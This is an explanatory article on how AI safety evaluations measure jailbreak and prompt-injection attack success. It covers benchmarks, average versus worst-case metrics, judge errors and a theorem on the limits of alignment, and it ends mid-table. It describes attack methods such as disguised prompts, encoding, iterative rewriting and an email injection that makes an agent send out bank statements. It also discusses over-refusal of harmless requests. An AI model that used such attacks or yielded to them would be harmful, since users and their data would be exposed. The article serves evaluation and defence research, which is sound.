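# Should AI Safety Evaluations Report Worst-Case or Average Results?

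## What an attack success rate measures

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent or a phishing email aimed at a particular person. Some users try to get around these refusals, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of how often they succeed. In its simplest form, a tester sends a model a list of harmful requests and calculates the fraction that get a harmful answer.

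An attack success rate is easy to calculate, but what to count is much less settled. A model that refuses a request the first time may answer it the tenth time, and an attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again. Two careful testers can therefore correctly report very different rates for the same system.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or from obeying an intruder. Refusal training, the most familiar kind, changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block what they flag as dangerous. Account bans remove a user's access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced models, sorts safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards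 prevent people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from reaching it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Developers now tend to combine several kinds, which the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

An attack success rate depends on which safeguards the tester faces. A tester who sends prompts to a bare model mostly measures its refusal training. One who uses the public product also faces its filters and may be banned after many suspicious messages.

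A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model acts against its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an AI agent to deal with the overnight email. One email, sent by an attacker, contains text that leads the agent to look for bank statements and send them on. People often confuse the two, so Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote a post saying that they are different.

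Jailbreaks and prompt injections also call for different tests. A jailbreaker uses the model directly, sees every refusal and can try again at once. Someone who plants text in a web page may have to wait for a victim to visit it and may never see how the model responded. A successful prompt injection usually results in an action, such as sending an email or making a purchase, while a successful jailbreak usually results in text.

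### One test from start to finish

An unusually well-documented example comes from MLCommons, which maintains shared benchmarks for AI systems. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download.

The test begins with a choice of attack goals, which are the harmful results an attacker seeks, as distinct from any one attempt to get them. Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 public prompts on twelve models. They kept only the prompts that at least two models answered unsafely, ranked those by how many models had answered safely, and took the top 75 in each of eleven categories of harm. Two human reviewers then picked 24 per category, for 264 in all. This is a sensible way to find dangerous requests that most models resist, but it affects the result because it excludes any request that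 all twelve models refused.

The tester next chooses the attacks, either sending each request as it stands or disguising it, for example by setting it in a role-play or encoding it. Maple and colleagues took twelve disguises from published research, practitioner reports and community submissions (they later dropped one from the analysis because their scoring system could not handle it). They tuned the settings on about fifteen practice prompts against three models, then left the prompts unchanged. This is a fixed-prompt test, even though most of the prompts are jailbreaks, because the tester writes the prompts in advance and does not change them in response to the system under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or revises the prompts based on the particular defence and its responses.

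The tester then collects responses. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next, so the number of responses the tester draws for each prompt matters. Maple and colleagues assume that an attacker submits one prompt and gets one response.

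A judge decides which responses count as successes for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a rule (such as "the response contains no refusal phrase") or another model. In the MLCommons test, it is a group of language models calibrated against human labels. They score each response from 0 to 2 on whether it gives the user practical help. In most categories they also score whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, since a response can condemn an act and then explain how to carry it out. For prompt injections, success can mean either that the injection diverts the agent or that the attacker gets the intended outcome. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a benchmark for AI agents that browse the web, which counts the two separately. Judges also make mistakes, sometimes enough to change which system looks safer.

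Finally, the tester aggregates the results. Across all eight models, 11.08% of responses to the undisguised requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% of responses to the disguised ones. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests than to the undisguised ones. Maple and colleagues do not determine why. The models may have been robust, misread the disguised prompts, or refused them because they looked like jailbreaks, or the judge may have made errors.

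### Goals, attempts and what the attacker may spend

The MLCommons figures are shares of responses, while many published attack success rates are shares of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, when researchers usually compute the fraction of goals that the attacker achieved. An attempt at a goal consists of one prompt and one response. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of fifty goals, there are five hundred attempts but only fifty goals, and a goal may count as achieved even if only one of its ten attempts worked.

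*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three measures in use, all called attack success rate. A tester can average success over all the attempts at each goal, count a goal as achieved if any of N attempts succeeds, or count it as achieved if any of several different attacks succeeds. The second and third measures cannot fall as the tester adds attempts, because one success is enough for a goal to count.

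Which version is appropriate depends on whom the developer is worried about. A threat model describes who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and can access, and what resources they have. In the MLCommons test, the attacker is an outsider who sees only the prompt box, wants one of eleven kinds of harmful content, and has one message in which to get it. Maple and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt over several turns of a conversation. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers name the threat actors they have in mind when they state what their safeguards are for. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether a low ASR came from strong safeguards or from assuming a weak attacker.

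The attack budget, the last item in the threat model, is the resources available to the attacker. It may be a number of attempts or queries, an amount of computation, a sum of money or some hours of skilled work. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, point out that a limited budget forces a choice between trying new attacks and repeating old ones. Repetition shows how reliably each attack works. When they ran 384 attacks fifty times each against one system, many almost never worked, while others worked on a fair share of their runs. A single run of each would have recorded only a success or failure and missed the difference.

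Attack budgets measured in different units are hard to compare. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attacks. One uses two other models to rephrase a request repeatedly, and draws up to nine responses from the target model for each goal. Another runs 250 steps of numerical search for a string of characters to add to the request, and draws one response for the finished string. Counting only the target's responses makes the search attack seem to need less effort, although the search takes a great deal of computation.

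### Three scores for one system

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a chatbot and a list of 200 harmful requests, each representing a separate goal. The chatbot always refuses 140 of them in their original wording. It complies with each of the other 60 at random, about once in fifteen tries. The same judge scores every response and, for simplicity, never makes a mistake.

| What happens | Responses drawn per goal | Goals achieved, of 200 | ASR, as a share of goals |
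|---|---|---|---|
| A tester sends each prompt once | 1 | 4 | 2% |
| A tester sends each prompt 100 times, unchanged | 100 | 60 | 30% |
| An attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal | up to 100 | 150 | 75% |

All three scores are accurate for the same chatbot on the same day. The score rises from 2% to 30% only because each request gets more tries. A request that works on average once in fifteen tries will almost certainly work at least once in a hundred (for independent tries with success chance p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k). The share of *attempts* that succeed is still 2%, since about 400 of the 20,000 responses are harmful, so a developer could run the hundred-try test and truthfully report the lower number.

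The rise from 30% to 75% comes instead from rewriting the requests. The chatbot always refuses 140 of them in their original wording, and would even if an attacker repeated them a million times, but an attacker who rewrites them can get answers to 90. Rewriting uses the same number of responses as repetition, but it also takes skill or a second model to do the work.

Each figure is relevant to a different kind of attacker. The 2% is about right for a person who types one of these requests and gives up if refused. The 30% is closer for someone who is patient or has a short script that resends the prompt. The 75% applies to a determined attacker with some ability. It is only a lower bound on the worst case, which is the highest success rate that any attack in a stated set could reach.

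Real models also comply with more requests when each is tried many times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. With one response per request, the model complied with none of them. They then drew 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in their software, and a judge built on another language model found at least one success for half of the requests. (Counting every response without a refusal phrase as a success gave 100%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%.) Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model, using 160 requests from an earlier study that had reported an ASR of 31% with one try per request. With 50 tries per request, at a much higher temperature, the ASR was 83%. This comparison is rougher because the two studies used different judges, and Chouldechova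 and colleagues argue that many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. Llama 2 is also several generations old. The experiments are good evidence that a model that refuses a request once may comply on another try, but we can't reliably infer from them how large the gap is in current systems.

### The question

An ASR measures how well a model's safeguards hold. How dangerous the model is depends just as much on what it can do once those safeguards are bypassed. Evaluators measure that capability separately, and the AI Security Institute treats the two as distinct lines of work. An attacker who breaks every safeguard gains very little if the model can provide no more chemistry than a school textbook, but even a low ASR may be too high for a model that could guide someone through making a weapon. In practice, capability can also affect the ASR. If a judge counts only useful help as a success,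 a model that complies but can't give useful help will get a low ASR. Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores next to capability scores because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

With capability set aside, the developer of the invented chatbot must choose one headline number for the safety report that accompanies the release. Most readers will remember that number, and many will compare it with a competitor's. The AI Security Institute lists tests on existing datasets and red-teaming (attacks that people or programs carry out on the developer's behalf) among the kinds of evidence a developer might gather, but this list does not settle which should come first. The developer has to decide whether to lead with the 2%, the 30% or the 75%, and which details readers need beside it to know what it means (the number of tries, the attacker's freedom to adapt, the goals, the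 judge).

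## Average scores on fixed prompts

The 2% score for the invented chatbot is an average over a fixed list of prompts, and it matters only if it holds beyond the list. Statisticians use the word "estimand" for the quantity that a measured number should estimate. Here, the estimand is the chance that the chatbot responds harmfully to a prompt picked at random from some larger collection, such as all the harmful requests users will send next year.

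Let q(x) be the chance that the system responds harmfully to prompt x, and let D(x) be the share of the larger collection that consists of x. The tester wants to estimate the sum of D(x) × q(x) over all prompts. If the tester draws the list at random from that collection, the average score equals this sum in expectation, and a longer list tends to bring it closer. If the list follows some other distribution L, the score estimates the sum of L(x) × q(x) instead. The difference between the two sums is a bias, and adding more prompts from L does not reduce it.

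Suppose a chatbot gives harmful responses to 1% of plainly worded requests and to 20% of requests disguised as fiction. A test with nine plain requests for every disguised one has an expected harmful-response rate of 2.9%. If the people who misuse the chatbot disguise half of their requests, they succeed 10.5% of the time. With 12,000 prompts in the nine-to-one mix, the 95% confidence interval around a measured rate of 2.9% runs from about 2.6% to 3.2%. That interval accounts for chance in which prompts the tester drew, but not for a mix that differs from actual misuse, so 10.5% lies far outside it. Someone who knows that fiction works will use it every time and succeed on 20% of attempts.

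Test makers cannot easily find out what mix of harmful requests a system will face, and the mix changes as attackers learn. Many instead spread their prompts across categories of harm. Maple and colleagues, for example, gave every category the same number of requests, regardless of whether people ask about defamation as often as about weapons. This is a reasonable way to cover every category, but the average then describes a mix of requests that the testers designed.

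### HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench

Researchers released three influential test sets in 2024. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to replace the incompatible tests used in earlier papers on automated attacks. They counted at least nine such tests. They used GPT-4 to combine four AI companies' usage policies into one summary, which guided them as they wrote 510 attack goals by hand. They removed or changed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. They set aside 100 goals for development and 410 for testing, and their rules forbid tuning attacks or defences on the 410.

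HarmBench fixes the goals, but the tester chooses how to turn each goal into a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models. One method sends the request unchanged, which makes a fixed-prompt test. Others search for wording that works on the particular model. Two HarmBench scores can therefore come from tests of very different strength. Every model did badly against at least one attack, although each attack had a low success rate on at least one model.

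The score is the share of prompts that draw out the harmful behaviour. The model always picks the most likely next word, so sending the same prompt again should produce the same response. The judge, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, counts a clear attempt at the behaviour as a success even if, for example, the malicious code would not run, so a model does not score as safer just because it is incompetent. Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the length of the responses, because they found that length alone could change the score by up to 30% under the cruder scoring rules of earlier papers.

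StrongREJECT's judge grades how specific and convincing a response is, as well as whether the model refused, because many apparent jailbreaks produce answers of little use. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics. It also includes a public archive of attack prompts so that other researchers can repeat published results.

Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, lists HarmBench among the widely used safety benchmarks, but objects that such tests allow only a single message and so understate the risk from attackers who keep trying. All three sets have been public for more than two years, long enough for developers to have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. The sets now seem more useful for comparing attacks on a common set of goals than for showing that a new model is safe.

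### AILuminate and the Resilience Gap

AILuminate, a family of tests from MLCommons, is larger and better protected. Its safety test has about 24,000 prompts per language in twelve categories of harm. Half are public, for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for official tests. Each item consists of one prompt and one response, which a group of models judges. MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models by the time it published *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, an overview of AILuminate.

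Systems receive grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". Only the top grade has an absolute threshold, under 0.1% unsafe responses. The others are relative to a reference system, and "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many unsafe responses as the reference. A system can therefore earn a "Good" grade while giving many unsafe responses. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, "Good" covers rates from 7.7% to 23.1%.

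Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced that jailbreak test. They took 1,200 prompts from the public practice set and sent them to 39 open-weight models, first unaltered and then disguised by each of a set of known jailbreak tactics. Their headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate without attack − safe-response rate under attack

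The safe-response rate averaged 79.89% without attack and 60.07% under attack, a gap of about 19.8 percentage points. Of the 39 models, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Because the requests and the judge stay the same, the gap should isolate the effect of disguising the requests. A plain safety score can't isolate this effect, since two systems with the same score may differ greatly in how easily a disguise gets past them.

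However, the gap alone can mislead. A system that falls from 99% safe to 89% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5. The second system looks more resilient, but it responds unsafely to 45% of the attack prompts, compared with 11% for the first. Readers need both rates as well as the difference, and Goel and colleagues report all three.

The gap also depends on which tactics the testers include, because every tactic has equal weight. If two tactics each lower a system's safe-response rate by 40 points, the gap is 40. If the testers add eight weak tactics that each lower the rate by 2 points, the gap drops to 9.6, although the system is as easy to break as before. Goel and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their results, where two tactics had a large effect and the weakest had almost none. They say that the grade is not an assessment of risk, since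 an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Judge errors are another problem. Goel and colleagues checked their judge on a sample of 921 items that they had put through the attacks. It marked 29.7% of safe responses as unsafe and 17.1% of unsafe responses as safe. At those error rates, it would mark at least 29.7% of any system's responses unsafe, even if all of them were safe. But it marked only 20.1% unsafe when the prompts were undisguised, so it probably made fewer false alarms on those prompts than on the disguised ones. If so, part of the 19.8-point gap comes from the judge rather than the models.

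MLCommons spent the next year working on methodology. In February 2026, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues proposed choosing attacks from a classification of how they work, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They argued that familiar jailbreak styles dominate existing test sets, and that without a shared structure nobody can tell whether the models have improved or the attacks have changed.

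The v1.0 benchmark of October 2026 found an average gap of 7.57 points, well under half of the earlier figure. The requests, attacks, models and judge have all changed, so the drop is not evidence that models became safer. The three smallest of the eight models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the other five averaged roughly zero. Including more small models would alone have made the overall average much larger.

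### What averages are good for

A fixed-prompt test is quick to run once someone has written the prompts, because the tester only has to send them and have a judge score the responses. Searching for attacks is much slower. Mazeika and colleagues' strongest search method took about 20 minutes on a data-centre chip to produce one prompt against a fairly small model. At that rate, producing one prompt for each of HarmBench's 400 text-only goals would take more than five days on a single chip.

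A fixed list also makes it easy to compare versions of the same system. If a chatbot responded safely to 1,180 of 1,200 prompts last month and to 1,120 after an update, the update has probably damaged something, and the developer can read the new failures to find out what. The list, the judge and the settings have to stay the same for this purpose, but the prompts don't have to represent real attackers. Goel and colleagues recommend rerunning their test whenever a model changes and setting a maximum acceptable gap before release.

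For ordinary use, an average is often the right summary. Most people who ask a chatbot about medicines or self-defence are not trying to get a harmful answer. If one ordinary conversation in a thousand contains dangerous advice, a million will contain about a thousand cases, and a developer would want to know that number. The developer would learn much less about those users from the worst prompt anyone could devise. But the test prompts need to resemble ordinary conversations, which lists of harmful requests generally don't.

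Needless refusals should also be reported as an average, since each one inconveniences a legitimate user. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety, pairs each of its more than 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless counterpart. It gives every model one score for risky responses and another for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have the best possible risk score but the worst possible refusal score, so a developer could not use the risk score alone to conceal that a system is unhelpful.

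Known attacks can also set a minimum standard, because a bad result on a fixed test is much stronger evidence than a good one. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, uses them this way in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It says that resisting a set of popular jailbreak techniques doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, but that failing to resist them shows that its safeguards fall short of the state of the art.

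### Why good scores lose their value

Developers fix the attacks they know about. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about an automated attacker the company uses in training, describes a class of prompt injection that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed test of such attacks would correctly show a large improvement against that class, but the result would be weak evidence about attacks that nobody had reported when the developer trained the model.

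HarmBench shows more clearly how training on one attack can distort a comparison. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against a numerical search attack. That attack then succeeded against the new model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B. But when results were averaged over a larger set of attacks, the new model came third, behind both Llama 2 models. The training had helped against every attack they tried, but less against attacks unlike the one used in training.

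Training on the test prompts themselves causes a similar problem, so evaluators usually keep the prompts private. MLCommons also withholds the attacks in its v1.0 benchmark. But secrecy hides the attacks' exact wording better than their style, because they come from known families that developers can still train against. Maple and colleagues warn that a system may learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless. Its score would improve while it became less useful, which is another reason to test harmless prompts alongside harmful ones.

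Even a carefully written set of prompts can favour some models over others. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them without targeting a particular model. A colleague who had not seen any model's responses then chose which prompts to use. Models with fewer seriously harmful responses ranked higher. Scale AI acknowledged that the writers had practised most on three models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Those models might have had an advantage if earlier attacks had entered the training data, or a disadvantage if the writers had learned their weaknesses. A confidence interval on the number of failures would reveal neither bias. Scale AI has listed the leaderboard as deprecated since January 2025. A ranking of models from that period is little help to someone choosing among 2026 models, though the leaderboard's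 retirement doesn't prove that the prompts had become too easy.

Scores can also saturate, meaning they get too close to the maximum to separate one system from another. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness evaluations. The models scored above 97% on several of OpenAI's own tests of prompt injection in browsing and developer tools. At that level, even a large reduction in failures adds less than three points to the score, and a judge that misgrades a few responses in a hundred can hide the improvement.

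This is a company's account of its own models, and the 97% figure concerns prompt injections, not jailbreaks. Other systems still have much room to improve. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reported that combinations of publicly documented techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks (single methods that work across most harmful requests in a domain) on each of two leading models and none on two others. Known attacks still distinguished the weaker pair from the stronger pair, but they could not show which of the stronger two was safer.

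If a model passes all 1,000 prompts on a list, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, because a model that failed that often would pass all 1,000 only about one time in twenty. This limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those on the list, so it doesn't limit how often an attacker could succeed with a different kind of prompt.

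## What worst case can mean for a language model

An attacker looks for whichever prompt works, so the natural figure to set beside an average is a worst case. If A is a set of attacks and s(a) is the success rate of attack a, then

worst case over A = the maximum of s(a) over all a in A

Adding attacks to the set can raise this number but never lower it, so a worst case means little until the tester says which attacks the set contains. Researchers have used a similar definition for years to study image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. Their version is much more precise than anything available for chatbots.

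### Small changes to a picture

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. With images, the attacker usually changes a picture's pixels slightly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes the usual limit on the attacker, which is that a changed picture x′ counts only if it lies within a small distance ε of the original x. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that answered "dog" would be right.

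They give this formula for worst-case loss:

average over pictures x with correct label y of [ maximum over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here f is the classifier and L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of pictures that the attacker can make the classifier mislabel. The maximum is inside the average because the attacker can choose a different change for each picture.

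Random testing is a poor way to find such a maximum. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, while an adversary who searches for one might find it. There are usually too many permitted changes to compute the maximum exactly, so researchers find upper and lower bounds on it.

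A certified bound comes from above. It is a proof that no permitted change can do more than a certain amount of damage. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) gives a simple one. If the loss never changes by more than K times the distance moved, then

loss after any permitted change ≤ original loss + K × ε

Suppose the original loss is 0.2, K is 5 and ε is 0.03. Then the loss cannot exceed 0.35. With the most common loss function, any loss below about 0.69 means that the classifier assigns the correct label a probability above one half, so no permitted change can fool it on this picture. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented. But K has to hold for every input the attacker can produce, and a large K makes the bound useless.

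An attack gives a bound from below. If the attacks that a tester tries fool the classifier on 30% of pictures, the best possible attack fools it on at least 30%. Therefore

success rate of the attacks tried ≤ worst case ≤ certified bound

A failed attack doesn't establish the worst case, because a better search might have succeeded. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), two attacks on the same classifier gave estimates of its robust accuracy (the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under attack) that differed by more than 22 percentage points. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for weak attacks. The tester modifies the defence so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then runs the same attack again. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure against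 the original defence is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that finds the planted weakness may still miss others.

Researchers also standardised their attacks after others had broken many published defences. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a suite that needs no tuning for each new defence. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 classifiers. They recommended it as a minimum test and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

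*RobustBench* (2020) built a public leaderboard around the AutoAttack suite. It had more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Each entry lists the accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known accuracy, so it can reflect a later, stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

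### Prompts have no natural limit

Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can ask in any words, in any language and at almost any length, without having to stay close to an original, as someone altering a picture does. The attempt succeeds if the answer helps them. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problems researchers now study with language models are less clearly defined and harder to solve than the earlier problem of small changes to pictures.

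If an evaluation doesn't limit the attacker's prompts or number of tries, the worst-case attack success rate could be close to 100% for every model, which would reveal little about how hard each one is to break. A prompt that already contains the harmful text and asks the model to copy it might work on almost any model, but the attacker would gain nothing. A model that picks its words at random also usually gives every possible answer some chance, though some settings rule out the least likely words. When every answer is possible, an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually get a harmful one.

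Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a version of this worry into a theorem. They describe a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone enters a prompt, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s then changes the odds between the two components:

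odds of the bad component after s = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

If the bad component is much more likely than the good one to produce text like s, the odds shift towards the bad component and the model continues in the same vein. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from the bad component adds at least β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. The added sentences then overcome any starting weight above zero. They score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad component's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. The theorem is that some prompt of length

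n = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/δ) + ln 4) sentences

brings the whole model's average score below γ + δ, for any small δ.

This is alarming because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. If α is about two in a billion (so that ln(1/α) is 20), β is 5 and δ is 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the attacker would need eight. The initial values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated from models in Meta's Llama family.

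They also tried the method on Llama 2 13B chat. Since they could not extract the bad component from the model, they fine-tuned a copy to show a bad behaviour and used sentences from the copy as prompts. The chat model took on the behaviour after roughly three sentences, close to their estimate. A preset instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The argument's weak point is its assumptions about the bad component. Any model can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem requires a part that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the prompt gets. A fine-tuned copy that behaves this way suggests, but does not show, that the original model contains such a part. The behaviours tested in the experiments were all attitudes, such as hostility to immigration, which a model can adopt without technical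 knowledge. The theorem also applies to a model on its own, whereas many products add filters. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail.

This result is a good reason to distrust claims that refusal training has made harmful answers impossible. It cannot help in choosing between two models, because the conclusion is the same for every α above zero. The prompt length an attacker needs does vary between models, so a useful worst case has to limit the attacker's resources, such as prompt length.

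### Three different maxima

Even when testers agree on a list of attacks and a limit on their use, "worst case" can refer to several different numbers. A tester can take the maximum over repeated samples of one prompt, over different attacks on one goal, or over goals. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists the confusion of single-trial with many-trial attacks among the common faults in safety evaluation.

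In the invented example below, a tester has four goals and three attacks. The first three percentage columns give the chance that a single response is harmful. The last gives the chance that at least one of ten independent responses to attack 1 is harmful.

| Goal | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Best attack for this goal | Attack 1, ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 2% | 30% | 10% |
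| B | 1% | 2% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 2% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 18% |
| D | 12% | 2% | 4% | 12% | 72% |
| Average | 4% | 9.5% | 13% | 22% | 27% |

Attack 1 succeeds 4% of the time on average. The rate rises to 27% if the tester takes the best of ten responses, or to 22% if the tester takes one response but uses the best attack for each goal. With attack 1 and one response, the rate for the most vulnerable goal, D, is 12%. A developer could describe any of these three higher rates as a worst-case result. An attacker who combines all three maxima, by trying attack 3 ten times on goal B, succeeds 99.4% of the time.

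The table contains another trap. Attack 3 is the best single attack, with an average of 13%, but an attacker who can switch between attacks reaches 22%. In general,

maximum over attacks of the average over goals ≤ average over goals of the maximum over attacks

The left side describes an attacker who uses one method for every goal, so a universal jailbreak raises it a lot. The right side describes an attacker who knows, or can find out, which attack works best for each goal. The formula for image classifiers is like the right side because it lets the attacker choose separately for each image.

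The maximum over goals is the least stable of these numbers because it can depend on a single goal. Without goal D, the maximum for attack 1 would drop from 12% to 2%. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) makes the same objection to worst-case robustness over a set of test images, where removing the worst image would probably change the result. A maximum over goals is still useful when achieving one of them would be catastrophic, but then it is better to name that goal and report its success rate separately.

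### Between the average and the maximum

An average gives a single very effective attack almost no weight, while a maximum counts only the most effective attack. Several measures lie between the two, and they require a probability distribution over attacks, which specifies how likely each one is.

Suppose a tester has 100 equally likely disguises for one request. Ninety-nine each succeed 1% of the time, and the other succeeds 90% of the time. If s is the success rate of a randomly chosen disguise and E is the average over disguises, the measures are as follows.

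| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average | E[s] | 1.9% |
| 95% quantile | smallest u that at most 5% of disguises exceed | 1% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | minimum over t of t + E[max(s − t, 0)] / 0.05 | 18.8% |
| q-norm, q = 2 | (E[s^q])^(1/q) | 9.1% |
| q-norm, q = 10 | (E[s^q])^(1/q) | 57% |
| Maximum | max s | 90% |

The quantile is unaffected by the dangerous disguise, because one in a hundred falls within the 5% that it excludes. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, averages the worst 5%, so it includes the disguise. The q-norm equals the average when q is 1 and approaches the maximum as q grows.

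Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed the q-norm for image classifiers. They argue that people usually want a measure between the average and the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary classifier had a lower average loss under random changes than one trained to resist attacks (0.453 against 0.733). At q = 10 the ordinary classifier already had the higher loss, and under a direct attack its loss was about 18.1, against about 1.4 for the other. They also found that random sampling badly underestimates the q-norm when q is large. At q = 1,000 it gave 1.2 for the ordinary classifier, while a method that concentrates on damaging changes gave 5.0.

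In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues object that q has no clear interpretation, and they use a quantile instead. A picture counts as safe if the classifier gets it right under, say, 99% of random changes. Because the quantile is hard to optimise, they train their classifier on conditional value at risk, which is never smaller than the quantile. By the 99% standard, their classifier was safe on 88.55% of CIFAR-10 pictures, more than five points ahead of every other method they tried. When an attacker chose the changes, their classifier got only 0.71% of pictures right. One of the classifiers trained against attacks scored 82.90% by the 99% standard and 50.02% under attack.

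Robey and colleagues aimed to resist most changes, not all, so this isn't a failure by their own standard. But it is a serious problem when such a measure is used for jailbreaks, because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. Intermediate measures are better suited to accidents, or to attackers who pick from a list without knowing which item is best.

The distribution is also much harder to justify for prompts than for images. Treating every small pixel change as equally likely is at least a clear convention, but there is no obvious way to assign probabilities to everything a person might type. Weak attacks can also dilute these measures, as they do the Resilience Gap. Adding 100 disguises that each succeed 1% of the time would cut the conditional value at risk in the example from 18.8% to 9.9%, but leave the maximum at 90%.

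### Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage

Most published jailbreak methods have settings, such as how many times to rewrite a prompt, and papers often report only one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, want papers to report two further numbers across all the combinations tested. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) shows how far the best combination is from the average one:

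VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if every combination works equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union Coverage is the share of goals that at least one combination achieves.

Two attacks were tested on 100 HarmBench goals. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the prompt in response to the target model's answers. The tests covered nine combinations of three sets of instructions for the second model and one, two or three rounds of rewriting. In bijection learning, the attacker teaches the target a code within the prompt and then asks the question in that code. The tests covered 36 combinations of its settings. All attack success rates (ASRs) below are shares of goals.

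| Attack and target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
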